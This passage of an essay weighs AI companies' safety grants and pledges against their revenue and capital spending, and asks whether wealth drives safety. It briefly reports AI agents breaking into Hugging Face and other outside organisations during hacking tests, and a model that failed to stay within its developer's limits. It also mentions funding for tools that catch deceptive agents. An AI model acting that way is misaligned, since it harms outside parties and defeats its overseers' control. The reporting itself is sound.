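The table omits an AI safety fund run by an industry body, which has given more than $5 million to 11 groups, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The projects include tools to catch AI agents that deceive their users and a system for detecting engineered proteins. With these grants included, the payments that are clearly for safety total tens of millions of dollars, perhaps somewhat over a hundred million, compared with promises worth hundreds of billions on paper.

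Donors may also choose other causes. Charities that send cash to poor households or fund research on wild animals are preparing for gifts from Anthropic's staff, and the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one founder will give to a savings programme for American children. Coefficient Giving, whose backers invested early in Anthropic, funds AI safety among other causes. It recently raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money mainly to global health, to $1 billion.

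Still, even a small part of this money would make a big difference in the cheapest areas of prevention. In May, WHO's contingency fund for outbreaks was about $80 million short of its target, a gap of less than a thousandth of the founders' pledge. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimates that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Over ten years, that would nearly pay for Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, but only if donors kept their promises and spent almost all of the money on it.

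### Next to the size of the boom

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned far more than that in capital spending for 2026, about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), and much of it is for AI data centres.

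The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants come to about $180 for every $1 million of that capital spending, or 0.02 per cent. If the Foundation's whole $1 billion counted as safety spending, which it should not, the figure would be about $1,400.

These ratios leave out other donors and all the safety research that companies do themselves. But if the true total were 20 times the resilience grants, or $2.6 billion, it would still be only about 0.4 per cent of the four companies' capital spending. It would also be about a two-hundredth of the 1.8 per cent of American GDP that Jones gives as a rough minimum to spend on the risk from AI, a gap too large for the omissions to plausibly explain.

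Safety research inside the companies is difficult to count because it serves both the public and the business. Anthropic says it keeps its safety research in the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Customers will pay more for a model that doesn't leak data or delete files by mistake, so a company would do some of this research even if it cared nothing about catastrophes.

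Companies also give help in kind, and its stated value can be more than they spend on it. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical support to defend essential services such as utilities against cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). If OpenAI sells access for more than it costs to provide, a dollar of free access costs the company less than a dollar, and the recipients may later become paying customers. Its biodefence programme similarly gives approved developers and government partners access to a specialised model (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

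Very little government spending on safety can be traced to AI revenue. Governments pay for bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute out of general taxation, and would need to fund them even if AI companies paid no tax. Anthropic reported its first operating profit only in the second quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, so its profits can't have contributed much tax yet. Taxes on employees' share sales could soon bring in far more, but legislators would still have to choose to spend the money on prevention, and past public budgets give little reason to expect that.

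### Paying for safety with delay

A company can also give up growth for the sake of safety. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The following month OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It announced a broader pause after another incident in September. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and in August the company said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

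Nobody outside the companies knows what these delays cost, but a rough calculation suggests they could cost more than the grants. Anthropic's revenue grew from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third. A two-week setback to that growth would have cut third-quarter revenue by about $0.9 billion, seven times the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants. A real pause probably costs less, since customers can keep using existing models and engineers can do other work, but a shelved release could cost more if customers move to a rival.

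Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slower progress across the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), two months after employees wrote a letter on the same subject. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate, but Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, as showing that Anthropic won't slow down alone and plays down how much it would pay for safety.

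Anthropic's revenue grew nearly twelvefold in 2025, but it then weakened a safety commitment. Its earlier safety policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One company's decision can't refute the luxury argument, but this one was the opposite of what the argument predicts, and the condition about competitors matches the models of rivalry.

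Other influential people oppose slowing down more openly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump promised the same month never to "stifle" AI. As long as a rival or a government can undo the effect of a pause, a company that pauses loses customers and gets only part of the safety benefit it wanted.

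### Whether wealth had anything to do with it

The timing of the pauses suggests that incidents prompted them. Both companies had grown quickly for years without pausing training on this scale, then did so within weeks of discovering that their agents had attacked outsiders. OpenAI's cyberdefence programme came less than two months after the Hugging Face attack. Public health budgets similarly rose after the anthrax letters, as did asteroid defence budgets after the Chelyabinsk meteor.

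Reputation and law mattered too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had to describe its risks to investors. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, the prospectus warned that AI could speed up the company's research so much that its safety work couldn't keep up. OpenAI's nonprofit gives money because of its 2015 charter and the 2025 agreement in which regulators settled how much of the company it would own. Without that agreement, investors might have kept the money.

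Wealth may have made it possible to act. A company close to bankruptcy can hardly afford to delay a product, but Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand, by Mowshowitz's count. It has also promised about $895 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity. That total equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue a year to recover what it has committed. A pause would leave some of that capacity idle while Anthropic still had to pay for it.

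An extra dollar matters less to a household as it gets richer, but a company that has borrowed against future growth, or promised to pay for it, can need the next dollar more than it did when it was small. Its owners may feel rich and, as the models predict, value safety more, but they would have to persuade other shareholders, lenders and suppliers to accept a loss.

The founders' pledges fit the luxury argument better than the companies' behaviour does. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, recalls talking with Amodei about which charities do the most good when both were doctoral students with nothing to give. They seem to have wanted to give before they had money, and the money let them do it. But such people are rare. The Financial Times counted just over 60 current and former Anthropic employees who had promised at least 10 per cent of their income through the charity Giving What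 We Can, and the company now employs 5,300 people. Other employees may give through other channels, and the historian Benjamin Soskis expects this generation of donors to move faster than earlier ones because they believe that AI is both very promising and very dangerous. That belief, though, would make people give more at any income.

Many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. After that, a better test of whether wealth raises spending on preventing catastrophes will be possible, because two people in the same job who joined a few months apart can hold very different fortunes. If the richer one gives a larger share of her money to this cause, wealth itself is the likely reason. The result might not apply to most of the people AI may make rich, because they didn't choose to work for a company that warns the public about AI.
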